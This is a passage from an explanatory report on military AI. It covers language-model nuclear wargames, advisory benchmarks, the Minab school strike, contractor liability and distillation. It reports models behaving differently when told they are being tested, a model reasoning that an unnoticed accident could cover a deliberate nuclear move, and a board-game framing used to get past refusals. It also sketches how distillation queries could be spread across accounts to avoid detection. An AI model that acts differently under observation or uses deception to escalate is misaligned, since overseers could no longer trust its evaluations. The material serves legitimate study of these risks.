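*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticizes the accidents. The 46 accidents could only make actions more severe, and they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. The post suggests that Claude avoided such a war partly through luck, and simple arithmetic supports this. Claude reached the level two steps below full nuclear war ten times. If each of those actions had a 10 percent chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, there would be about a 50 percent chance of at least one action becoming full nuclear war.

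The sample was also small, with each model making only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. If Claude started a full nuclear war in 19 percent of games on average, it would still get through 14 without one about 5 percent of the time, so its record does not show that it is safer than the other two. The evidence for GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is stronger. If its six wins and six losses were assigned to games at random, all four open-ended games would be losses only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had scenarios that were more frightening, such as a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

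The models played leaders, a role militaries do not give them. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes. A general can reject a model's advice, and the experiment did not measure how often a person would accept it. The three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages in the table are out of date as a description of what the Pentagon can buy.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such wargames teach researchers about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie designs wargames at Berkeley. They are not surprised that the models escalated, given the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how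 to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it properly. If they are right, a defense firm that trains a general model further on military documents could unintentionally make it more aggressive. EdgeRunner AI's published comparison with GPT-5 would not have revealed such a change, because it tested military knowledge rather than aggressiveness.

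### Models as advisers

Researchers had seen similar behavior in older models. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the results. All five models showed some early escalation, sometimes sudden and hard to predict. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

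*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario considerably affected their answers. According to Payne, they also did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

An experiment from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), comes closer to how a military would use a model. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, an AI data company, asked eight models what a government should do in 76 crises, each adaptable to different nuclear-armed countries. The models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all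 of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a military. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, its five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore receive very different advice. Consistency alone would not make the advice good, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, also recommended nuclear use most often.

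Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats or use also differed by country, at 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. American analysts would probably ask a model to predict an enemy's move more often than to recommend an American nuclear strike. A model that exaggerated North Korea's willingness to threaten or use nuclear weapons could make a dangerous American response seem reasonable. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear policies.

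*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also treated models as advisers, but its results look quite different. It presented the crisis as a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The enemy could not retaliate, a strike always won, and the instructions did not mention civilians. When its side was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 games in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

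In Japanese, Claude Sonnet never launched in that situation. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the facts of the game stayed the same. An American and a Japanese officer working together could conceivably get opposite advice from the same model.

Both experiments tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, but it always launched in Touchent's English game with a winning position. How a military sets up and questions a model may therefore affect the model's advice at least as much as which lab supplies it.

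### When a model knows it is a test

Models can also answer differently when the prompt mentions a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He asked about all 32 combinations of high or low chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

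The average answer was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing to start a war, and one version of Gemini fell from 26.8 to nearly zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterward.

This doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a military that announces a safety test may get more cautious advice during the test than its officers will get afterward. Testers can reduce the problem by also asking the model the same questions during ordinary planning work, without mentioning a test, and comparing the answers.

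Researchers also need to know how people would have answered. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland, that groups of American graduate students had already played. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

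By the second round, the models were little or no better than chance at choosing what the students chose. Both the models and the students took more severe actions as the crises continued. The students were not experienced leaders, and a model that disagreed with them may have been right. Still, the results are a good reason not to substitute a language model for people when preparing for a long crisis.

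### Weapons that react to each other

The evidence on fast weapons is thinner and mostly older. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Patriot crews could intervene, but they had little time to question what the computer showed them. The mistakes did not widen the war because the victims were American or British, but shooting down a neutral country's aircraft might have.

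*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. One wargame can show that this is possible but not how often it would happen.

Weapons without crews can also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been harder if a pilot had died. But a government that risks no pilots may send its drones closer to an enemy's border, giving the enemy more chances to shoot. It is unclear which effect is larger.

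None of the experiments with language models tested Anduril's Lattice, Palantir's Maven Smart System or Shield AI's autonomy software, and it is unclear whether these companies have tested their own products for escalation. This lack of evidence does not show that their products are safer. The labs look worse on this question partly because anyone can buy access to their models and test them in a simulated nuclear crisis, while few outsiders can test a drone's combat software.

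Testers could run a comparable test on the defense firms' systems by putting two fleets of simulated drone boats in the same strait, giving some of them faulty sensors, jamming their radios and repeating the encounter thousands of times. They would count how often one false alarm led to an exchange of fire, how many boats joined in, and how long it took a person to stop them. They would also need to test the fleets against other companies' software, because two systems that are cautious on their own might still escalate when they interact.

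The publicly reported failures are a little reassuring about the risk of escalation. The drone boats that failed during the Navy's 2025 exercise stopped, and a stalled boat is much less likely to start a battle than one that fires when it malfunctions.

### Slowing a crisis down

Delay is the simplest protection against bad advice. A general who waits an hour can ask for another satellite picture or call someone who knows the enemy's exercise schedule. He can also easily put the same question to the model several times. If some answers recommend a nuclear threat and others recommend doing nothing, he has learned not to rely on any of them. But this check won't catch a mistake the model repeats every time.

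Delays work less well for weapons under attack. A drone boat that waits ten minutes before returning fire will probably sink. A navy could let that boat defend itself but require a person's approval before any other boat joined in. In the strait example, this rule would have limited the battle to two boats, but it would also have left them without help for a few minutes.

Human approval can keep bad advice from being followed and prevent mistaken attacks, provided the person has the time and information to disagree. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He was suspicious because the system reported only a handful of missiles and ground radar did not confirm them. An officer who gets information only from the AI has no such grounds for doubt.

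People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A heavy workload makes this worse. An officer who has to approve or reject 240 targets in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each if they take no breaks.

The limits on area and time that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons keep a mistake from spreading, but they have to be used together. A drone with only a time limit could cross a border, since at 30 meters a second it can travel 72 kilometers in 40 minutes. It could keep circling after a ceasefire if it had only an area limit. Both limits can work without a radio link, but a drone that depends on satellite navigation may cross the boundary without detecting it if the enemy jams or fakes the signal.

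Recall lets a commander change her mind, which is especially valuable when a crisis ends suddenly. But it needs a working link, and an enemy who jams the link to protect himself also blocks the order to turn back. The designer could make the drone return automatically whenever it loses contact. That is probably acceptable for a reconnaissance drone but not for a weapon meant to operate under jamming, so the limits on area and time matter more for such a weapon.

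Defense firms build the weapons, so they are better placed than the labs to limit where and for how long a weapon can operate and to build in a way to recall it. A lab can make its model more cautious or have it present several options with the evidence against each, but neither kind of supplier can make a commander wait.

### What Washington and Beijing said

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's Asia trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

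*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller version of the quotation. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." The second part is narrower than the first, and he did not explain what counts as major, so it might not cover a drone's attack on a single truck.

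China's account was more general. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

Jensen and colleagues point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, had already said in some form that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement on all military decisions would go much further. But until the two governments explain the terms, outsiders can't tell whether a general who approves a model's recommendation after ten seconds is "involved," or whether a drone boat may return fire by itself. Neither government can check the other's software.

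An earlier agreement between China and the United States may be more useful during a crisis. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If their drone boats exchanged fire because of a faulty sensor, officials could use such a channel to explain the fault before either side retaliated.

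The other side would still have to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, a model could say publicly that its escalation had been an accident, or keep quiet and benefit from the fear it had caused. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent did not know about could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. To be believed, a government would need evidence it could share, such as the boat's sensor records, and would have to decide before a crisis how much of its software it was willing to reveal.

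## Who answers when a system causes harm

To show that its drone boat fired by accident, a government needs the boat's records. Investigators need similar records after an unlawful strike. Half a dozen companies may have supplied parts of the targeting system, and each can plausibly blame another company or the officer who gave the order.

### Twelve people at a water tanker

Suppose the truck under the trees was a water tanker. Maven's vision model labels it a missile launcher, and an analyst with 200 labels to check that day accepts this one at a glance. A language model summarizes the file on the site but leaves out a report that a tanker stops there every morning. The platform ranks the available weapons. A colonel orders the strike after 20 seconds, although the footage is a day old and she has an hour to request new footage. The missile kills twelve villagers queuing for water.

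The wrong label alone does not make the strike unlawful, because the law of war allows for reasonable mistakes. But attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and the colonel skipped an easy precaution.

| Who | Forum | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Court-martial (a military criminal trial) | What her screen showed, how long she looked, what else she could have checked |
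| Analyst | Court-martial or, more often, a reprimand | The footage, his training and workload, whether the label looked doubtful |
| Platform firm | Contract remedies, civil suit | The software version, the design of the screen, the Pentagon's instructions |
| Model lab | Contract remedies, civil suit | The request, the documents the model received, its answer, the model version |
| Testing office | Congress, government auditors | Test plans and results, any waivers |

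Prosecutors could charge the colonel with dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect, but such trials are rare. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but court-martialed none.

The colonel's lawyer would say that her screen showed a confirmed launcher, and the analyst's lawyer would point to the other 199 labels. To answer them, a prosecutor would need the platform's log of what the colonel and the analyst each opened and for how long. Some systems lack such a log, as the early version of the Army's NGC2 network did.

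Contract remedies belong to the Pentagon, which can demand a correction, withhold payment or cancel the contract, but none of these compensates the villagers' families. The Pentagon also has less leverage over a company it can't easily replace, and in Maven, Palantir is harder to replace than any lab.

The lab's part may be the hardest to reconstruct, because many systems that feed secret documents to a language model erase the exchange afterwards. Asking the model again won't show what the colonel read, since it samples its answers and may mention the tanker this time. If it omits the report in 30 of 100 repeats, investigators know only that the fault exists.

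Investigators also have to work out which faults contributed to the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the fault. If either a correct label or a complete summary would have been enough to stop the strike, the vision model's developer and the lab both contributed to it. But if an old military database also listed a launcher at the site, the strike might have happened even with a correct label. Investigators could test this by rerunning the case with one part corrected at a time, provided someone saved the inputs.

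The villagers' families could not realistically sue the testing office, because American law generally protects officials' policy judgments from such claims. Congress could still ask the office's director whether anyone had tested the vision model on water tankers. If the office had too few people to check, lawmakers would have to raise that with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut its staff.

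### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Other counts are higher. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly in both that attack and a strike on a sports center in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission can't put anyone on trial.

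OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon assessment found the United States at fault for the strike on the school, and that the military then opened a formal investigation that would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. KEYT reports that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more study.

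Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

The public therefore depends on leaks to learn what part AI played. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the most detailed account, which Bloomberg got from people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too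 much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that public information showed a school at the site and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old records and didn't compare older and newer pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed those warnings. The Decoder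 reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

These accounts are mostly consistent. The building had once been part of a naval base, and nobody had corrected the record. The software then passed the error along faster than people checked it. A more capable model given only the same record would probably have recommended the same building.

Anthropic's part is less clear. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times account in Oman Observer, reports that investigators examined whether an AI model was to blame. It also reports that Claude works alongside Maven but does not directly create targets. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the Pentagon reportedly used AI in Iran to rank targets and to evaluate whether striking them was legal. If a model evaluated the legality of striking the school,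 its output would be important evidence, but no public account shows that one did.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Bloomberg also described Maven as informing people's decisions. But that doesn't clear the suppliers of responsibility, and the officers aren't cleared by a bad recommendation either. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the attack could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake," because the military had to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school.

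Palantir's responsibility would depend partly on who decided how Maven handles old records. The software could have blocked any target whose record was years out of date until someone checked the record. If Palantir proposed such a block and the Pentagon rejected it to save time, the Pentagon is mainly at fault. If the Pentagon never considered the question and Palantir's engineers left the block out, Palantir bears more of the blame.

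### A helicopter hatch and an air conditioner

American courts ask much the same question when someone sues a military supplier. In the leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed during training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward.

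The U.S. Supreme Court created what lawyers call the government contractor defense. It protects a supplier from a claim that military equipment had a defective design if the supplier meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that nobody can sue the government for choosing one hatch over another. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, courts would second-guess the same military decision, and the manufacturer would probably pass the cost on to the government.

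The Court also said that if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because it could have included the feature and still fulfilled the contract. The defense also generally fails for a "stock model" that the government buys as is.

A contract for a custom drone can resemble either the one for the hatch or the one for the air conditioner. Suppose the Air Force studies two designs and orders the one whose warhead arms early, to save a second in combat. If a drone then explodes over a village on its way to the target, the manufacturer has a good defense, because the Air Force chose the feature that caused the harm. The contract looks more like the one for the air conditioner if the Air Force asks only for software that finds launchers on 90 percent of passes, and the company chooses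 the training pictures and leaves out water tankers.

After Hurricane Katrina, residents of New Orleans sued an engineering company, saying its work for the Army Corps of Engineers had contributed to the flooding. Judge Jerry Smith wrote for a federal appeals court that the company could not use the government contractor defense because the specifications for that work were not reasonably precise.

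It is harder to show that an adapted commercial model meets the first condition. The Pentagon can specify the server's security, the documents used for fine-tuning and the kinds of requests the model should answer. It does not specify the model's billions of weights, which result from training rather than from individual choices by the lab. If the fault comes from a change the Pentagon ordered, such as removing a filter, the lab could argue that the order was a precise specification. If the civilian version has the same fault, a court may treat the model as an off-the-shelf product.

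The lab would have another argument if the Pentagon knew of the fault and bought the model anyway. In a similar case before Judge Jon Newman, the government had approved a design, later learned that it was defective, and then bought replacement parts with the same defect. His court accepted the defense because reordering a product with a known flaw is also a government decision. Pentagon officials know that language models make things up. It is unclear whether that general knowledge would be enough, or whether they would have to know that this model tends to drop reports from long files.

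The second condition, conformity, is simplest for hardware. If the drawings call for six bolts and one drone leaves the factory with five, that drone does not conform. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, as opposed to a design defect, which affects every copy. Courts sometimes have to separate the two in a single case, as Barksdale (1993) had to in *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp*, which concerned a fatal aircraft accident.

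AI fits this division badly. A mistake learned in training appears in every copy, like a design defect, although no engineer designed it. If a contract allows one wrong label in 100, a model can conform to the contract and still mislabel the tanker. To show that the model did not conform, the families would have to prove that its error rate exceeded that limit, which takes far more than one error. They would also need to know which version the Pentagon had approved, since an update may have replaced it before the strike.

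The labs have some advantage on the third condition, a warning, because they publish known faults in system cards. Anthropic has also told the Pentagon in writing that its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Defense firms can warn their customers privately, and many presumably do, but outsiders can't check. A general notice that "the model may make mistakes" might not be enough if the lab had found that the model confuses tankers with launchers and had not disclosed it.

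This condition covers only the dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never tested its model on tankers has nothing to disclose. A buyer could correct this by requiring particular tests in the contract, along with all the results, including the bad ones.

### A soldier's lawsuit and what it leaves open

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped lower courts from extending the defense much further. The case concerned a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had supervised the man poorly, contrary to the Army's instructions.

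A lower court had thrown out Hencely's suit because the events took place in a war. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, and sent the case back. It held that working in a war zone does not protect a contractor from lawsuits over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorized. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the result as a "conduct-specific inquiry" in place of a blanket rule.

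The families at the water tanker would still face serious obstacles. Hencely was an American soldier suing over services, while the families would be foreign civilians suing over a weapon. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, reasoning that troops in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack, and that allowing suits against the weapon makers would impose that duty indirectly.

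It is unclear how much of that decision still applies after *Hencely*. The families could argue that the military never chose to have its software confuse tankers with launchers, and the supplier would reply that the military did choose to fire the missile. Courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The government can keep secret evidence out of a trial, which sometimes ends a case before a judge hears what went wrong.

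Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, worried that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders. An army has good reason to fear this during a war, but the public might learn from it whether a colonel ignored a warning or never saw one.

### Four hundred pages of contracts

A court can't apply any of the three conditions without knowing what the government ordered, and the public has seen very little of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages from the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and from later amendments, which the site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account quotes the documents extensively.

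The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." Under all four contracts, the labs may receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with test data for military uses. In return, they give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and brief it on how their newest models perform and what future ones may do. The labs' engineers and policy experts also join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate crises. Google was to report on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI."

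Cooperation between general model labs and the military could make the models safer, because a lab that knows how officers will use its model can test it for that job. It also makes it harder for the labs to defend themselves by saying that they sell a general tool and know little about what armies do with it.

The contracts also have the labs forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. A lab has an obvious reason to emphasize distant dangers that make its technology sound powerful and to say less about flaws in its current models, such as misreading dates, though it knows its unreleased models better than any outsider.

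OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, goes furthest. It provides for company engineers to help government staff set up and use the system, and they may work in "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands. These engineers provide a service, as Fluor did. If one of them connected the model to the wrong library against the military's instructions, *Hencely* would make it harder for OpenAI to avoid a suit just because the mistake happened in a war.

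The government blacked out much of what an investigator would want. In the same amendment, it withheld the entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who watches the model and what happens when it fails. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, it also removed descriptions of new products the Pentagon added as the projects grew. Biddle notes that the February text on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models" is missing too, although an earlier version of that passage, including the disputed clause on refusals, escaped redaction.

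The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That doesn't prove those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, thinks the close cooperation "casts some doubt" on the limits the labs say they have set. Her doubt is reasonable, but a lab can work closely with an army and still keep a limit, as Anthropic did when it lost its contract.

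The lawsuit did not cover Palantir or Anduril, so it can't show whether their contracts are more or less open. Labs publish system cards and usage policies, while the public information on defense firms comes from procurement records. Those records give the price of the Army's latest TITAN order, but the public can't look up how often analysts reject the targets that TITAN suggests.

A company listed on the stock market must also publish its finances and the main risks to its business, as Palantir has since 2020. A Brennan Center analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that Palantir's revenue from defense contracts had grown by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade. The company can face penalties for misleading investors, but its filings don't include how often a user attacked the wrong building. Outsiders can learn more about the finances of a listed defense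 firm than those of a lab, though they can learn more about the lab's models.

Secrecy can extend even to small projects. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000 for research and then released page after page of fully redacted documents when asked about it, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could exploit knowledge of which pictures fool a targeting model. Error rates by type of task would reveal much less, and the Pentagon could publish them without naming a unit or an operation.

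### What a supplier can see, and what it should do

A supplier that monitors how a customer uses its product may notice a problem that nobody in the military will report. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how this can work. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. That August, The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

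Microsoft ordered a new review, which it said used its own business records and not the customer's data. The records supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands. In September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

Microsoft's decision mattered because it cut off a military customer during a war without waiting for a court. But journalists found the problem after the company's own review had missed it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article. The surveillance could presumably continue on another company's servers, so the decision mainly ended Microsoft's part in it.

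There is no public sign that the cutoff endangered Israeli troops. An outage would be more dangerous in a missile defense system, which has to run continuously, than in an archive of phone calls, which can be offline for a day without affecting the outcome of a battle.

Anthropic's reported call to Palantir was a much weaker form of monitoring. It came after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, so it did not interrupt the operation. If Emil Michael's account of the call, which Anthropic disputes, is right, the company could not tell from its own records whether the military had used Claude in the raid.

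The Pentagon was understandably alarmed about depending on Anthropic, because a supplier that asks about one operation might refuse to support the next. But the dispute that followed gave other suppliers a reason not to ask such questions. That is a loss, because a lab that knows how its model performed in one raid could fix faults before the next.

Labs seem to know little about how troops use their models. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school in Minab. A company that doesn't know this can't correct any errors its model made or show that the model did not contribute to the harm.

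Defense firms are often better placed than general labs to see misuse. Palantir's software sits between the analyst and the weapon, and defense firms often send engineers to work beside the troops. But these firms also have more to lose by speaking up. There is no public case comparable to Microsoft's in which a defense firm cut off an armed force over how it used a product.

Automatic monitoring would reveal more than phone calls do, but it raises many false alarms. Suppose an army sends a model 100,000 requests a day, ten of which would help with something unlawful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the supplier blocked every flagged request, it would interrupt about 110 legitimate tasks for each unlawful one it stopped, and some of those legitimate tasks would be urgent.

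A supplier could instead send the alarms to government staff who have security clearances but no part in the operation, such as those who work for the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog. They could read the request, check the context and call the commander. This would keep secret operations hidden from the lab and relieve generals of the fear that a company might switch off a system during an attack. Because the process would be slow, it would be better at catching patterns than single strikes. It could catch, for example, a headquarters that approves every recommendation within seconds or keeps dismissing warnings about old records.

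The value of letting suppliers report warnings to a watchdog would depend on the watchdog's independence and on whether suppliers could go elsewhere if it ignored them. A contract could let a supplier take unanswered warnings to the congressional defense committees, which can receive classified information. It could also require the supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing a service for the military to move its data and retrain its staff, and longer notice for anything troops rely on to defend themselves.

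## How capabilities pass between civilian and military use

An army can use a civilian AI model without dealing with the company that made it, by downloading a published copy or by training its own model on the original's answers. A company that doesn't know who is using its model can't report them for misuse. Technology also moves from military to civilian use, as when a company that makes equipment for soldiers sells similar equipment to border guards.

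Civilians pay for most of a general model lab's research, so a military that buys from a lab gets far more than its own money could have developed. But its enemies can often get much of the same capability. A defense firm can more easily keep its products from an enemy, though it may also sell them for use on people in its own country.

### Four ways to get a civilian model

The simplest way for a military to use a civilian model is to buy access to it, which is how the general model labs supply GenAI.mil. The lab keeps the model's weights and can cut off access.

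Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer trains it on examples of good answers, say 50,000 correct descriptions of vehicles under trees, which adjusts the weights slightly until the model tends to write such answers. Labs fine-tune their own models, and defense startups fine-tune models made by other companies. The process is cheap enough for a small company to repeat many times. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out more than 40 full runs while developing EdgeRunner 20B.

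General model labs release most of the leading open-weight models. Defense firms adapt these models for armies, which they can do because the weights are public. A model's license may forbid military use, but a foreign army has little reason to comply.

Distillation works even when a lab keeps its weights secret. A developer sends the lab's stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The lab may not notice if the developer spreads the million questions over 5,000 accounts and 20 days, because each account would send only ten a day, like an ordinary user's.

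Distillation does not always help. FitzGerald and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, write out reasoning to go with their military training data. Models trained with this reasoning did worse in every case than otherwise identical models trained without it. The team suspects this was because its goal was to add knowledge, not to improve reasoning. Companies that build general models have more to gain from distillation, and US officials accuse several Chinese ones of using it on a very large scale.

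### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They wanted it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

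The Chinese military now has good domestic models to choose from. In October 2025, Reuters found references to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in about a dozen of the military's procurement notices from that year. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had also shown a combat-support vehicle that used DeepSeek. Procurement notices are evidence of what an army wants to buy, not of how well those products work, and arms manufacturers tend to exaggerate.

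Still, the change matters for American policy. If the U.S. government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama, ChatBIT's developers would have lost a useful starting point. A similar ban today would hinder them much less.

It would also not affect distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. If they are right, the Chinese military could gain abilities from a closed American model by downloading a model that a Chinese company had distilled from it and published. Neither OpenAI's cloud-only contract nor Anthropic's limits on weapons would bind the Chinese military.

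People disagree about how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the US government sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. No public evidence shows how much any Chinese military system has gained from distilling an American model.

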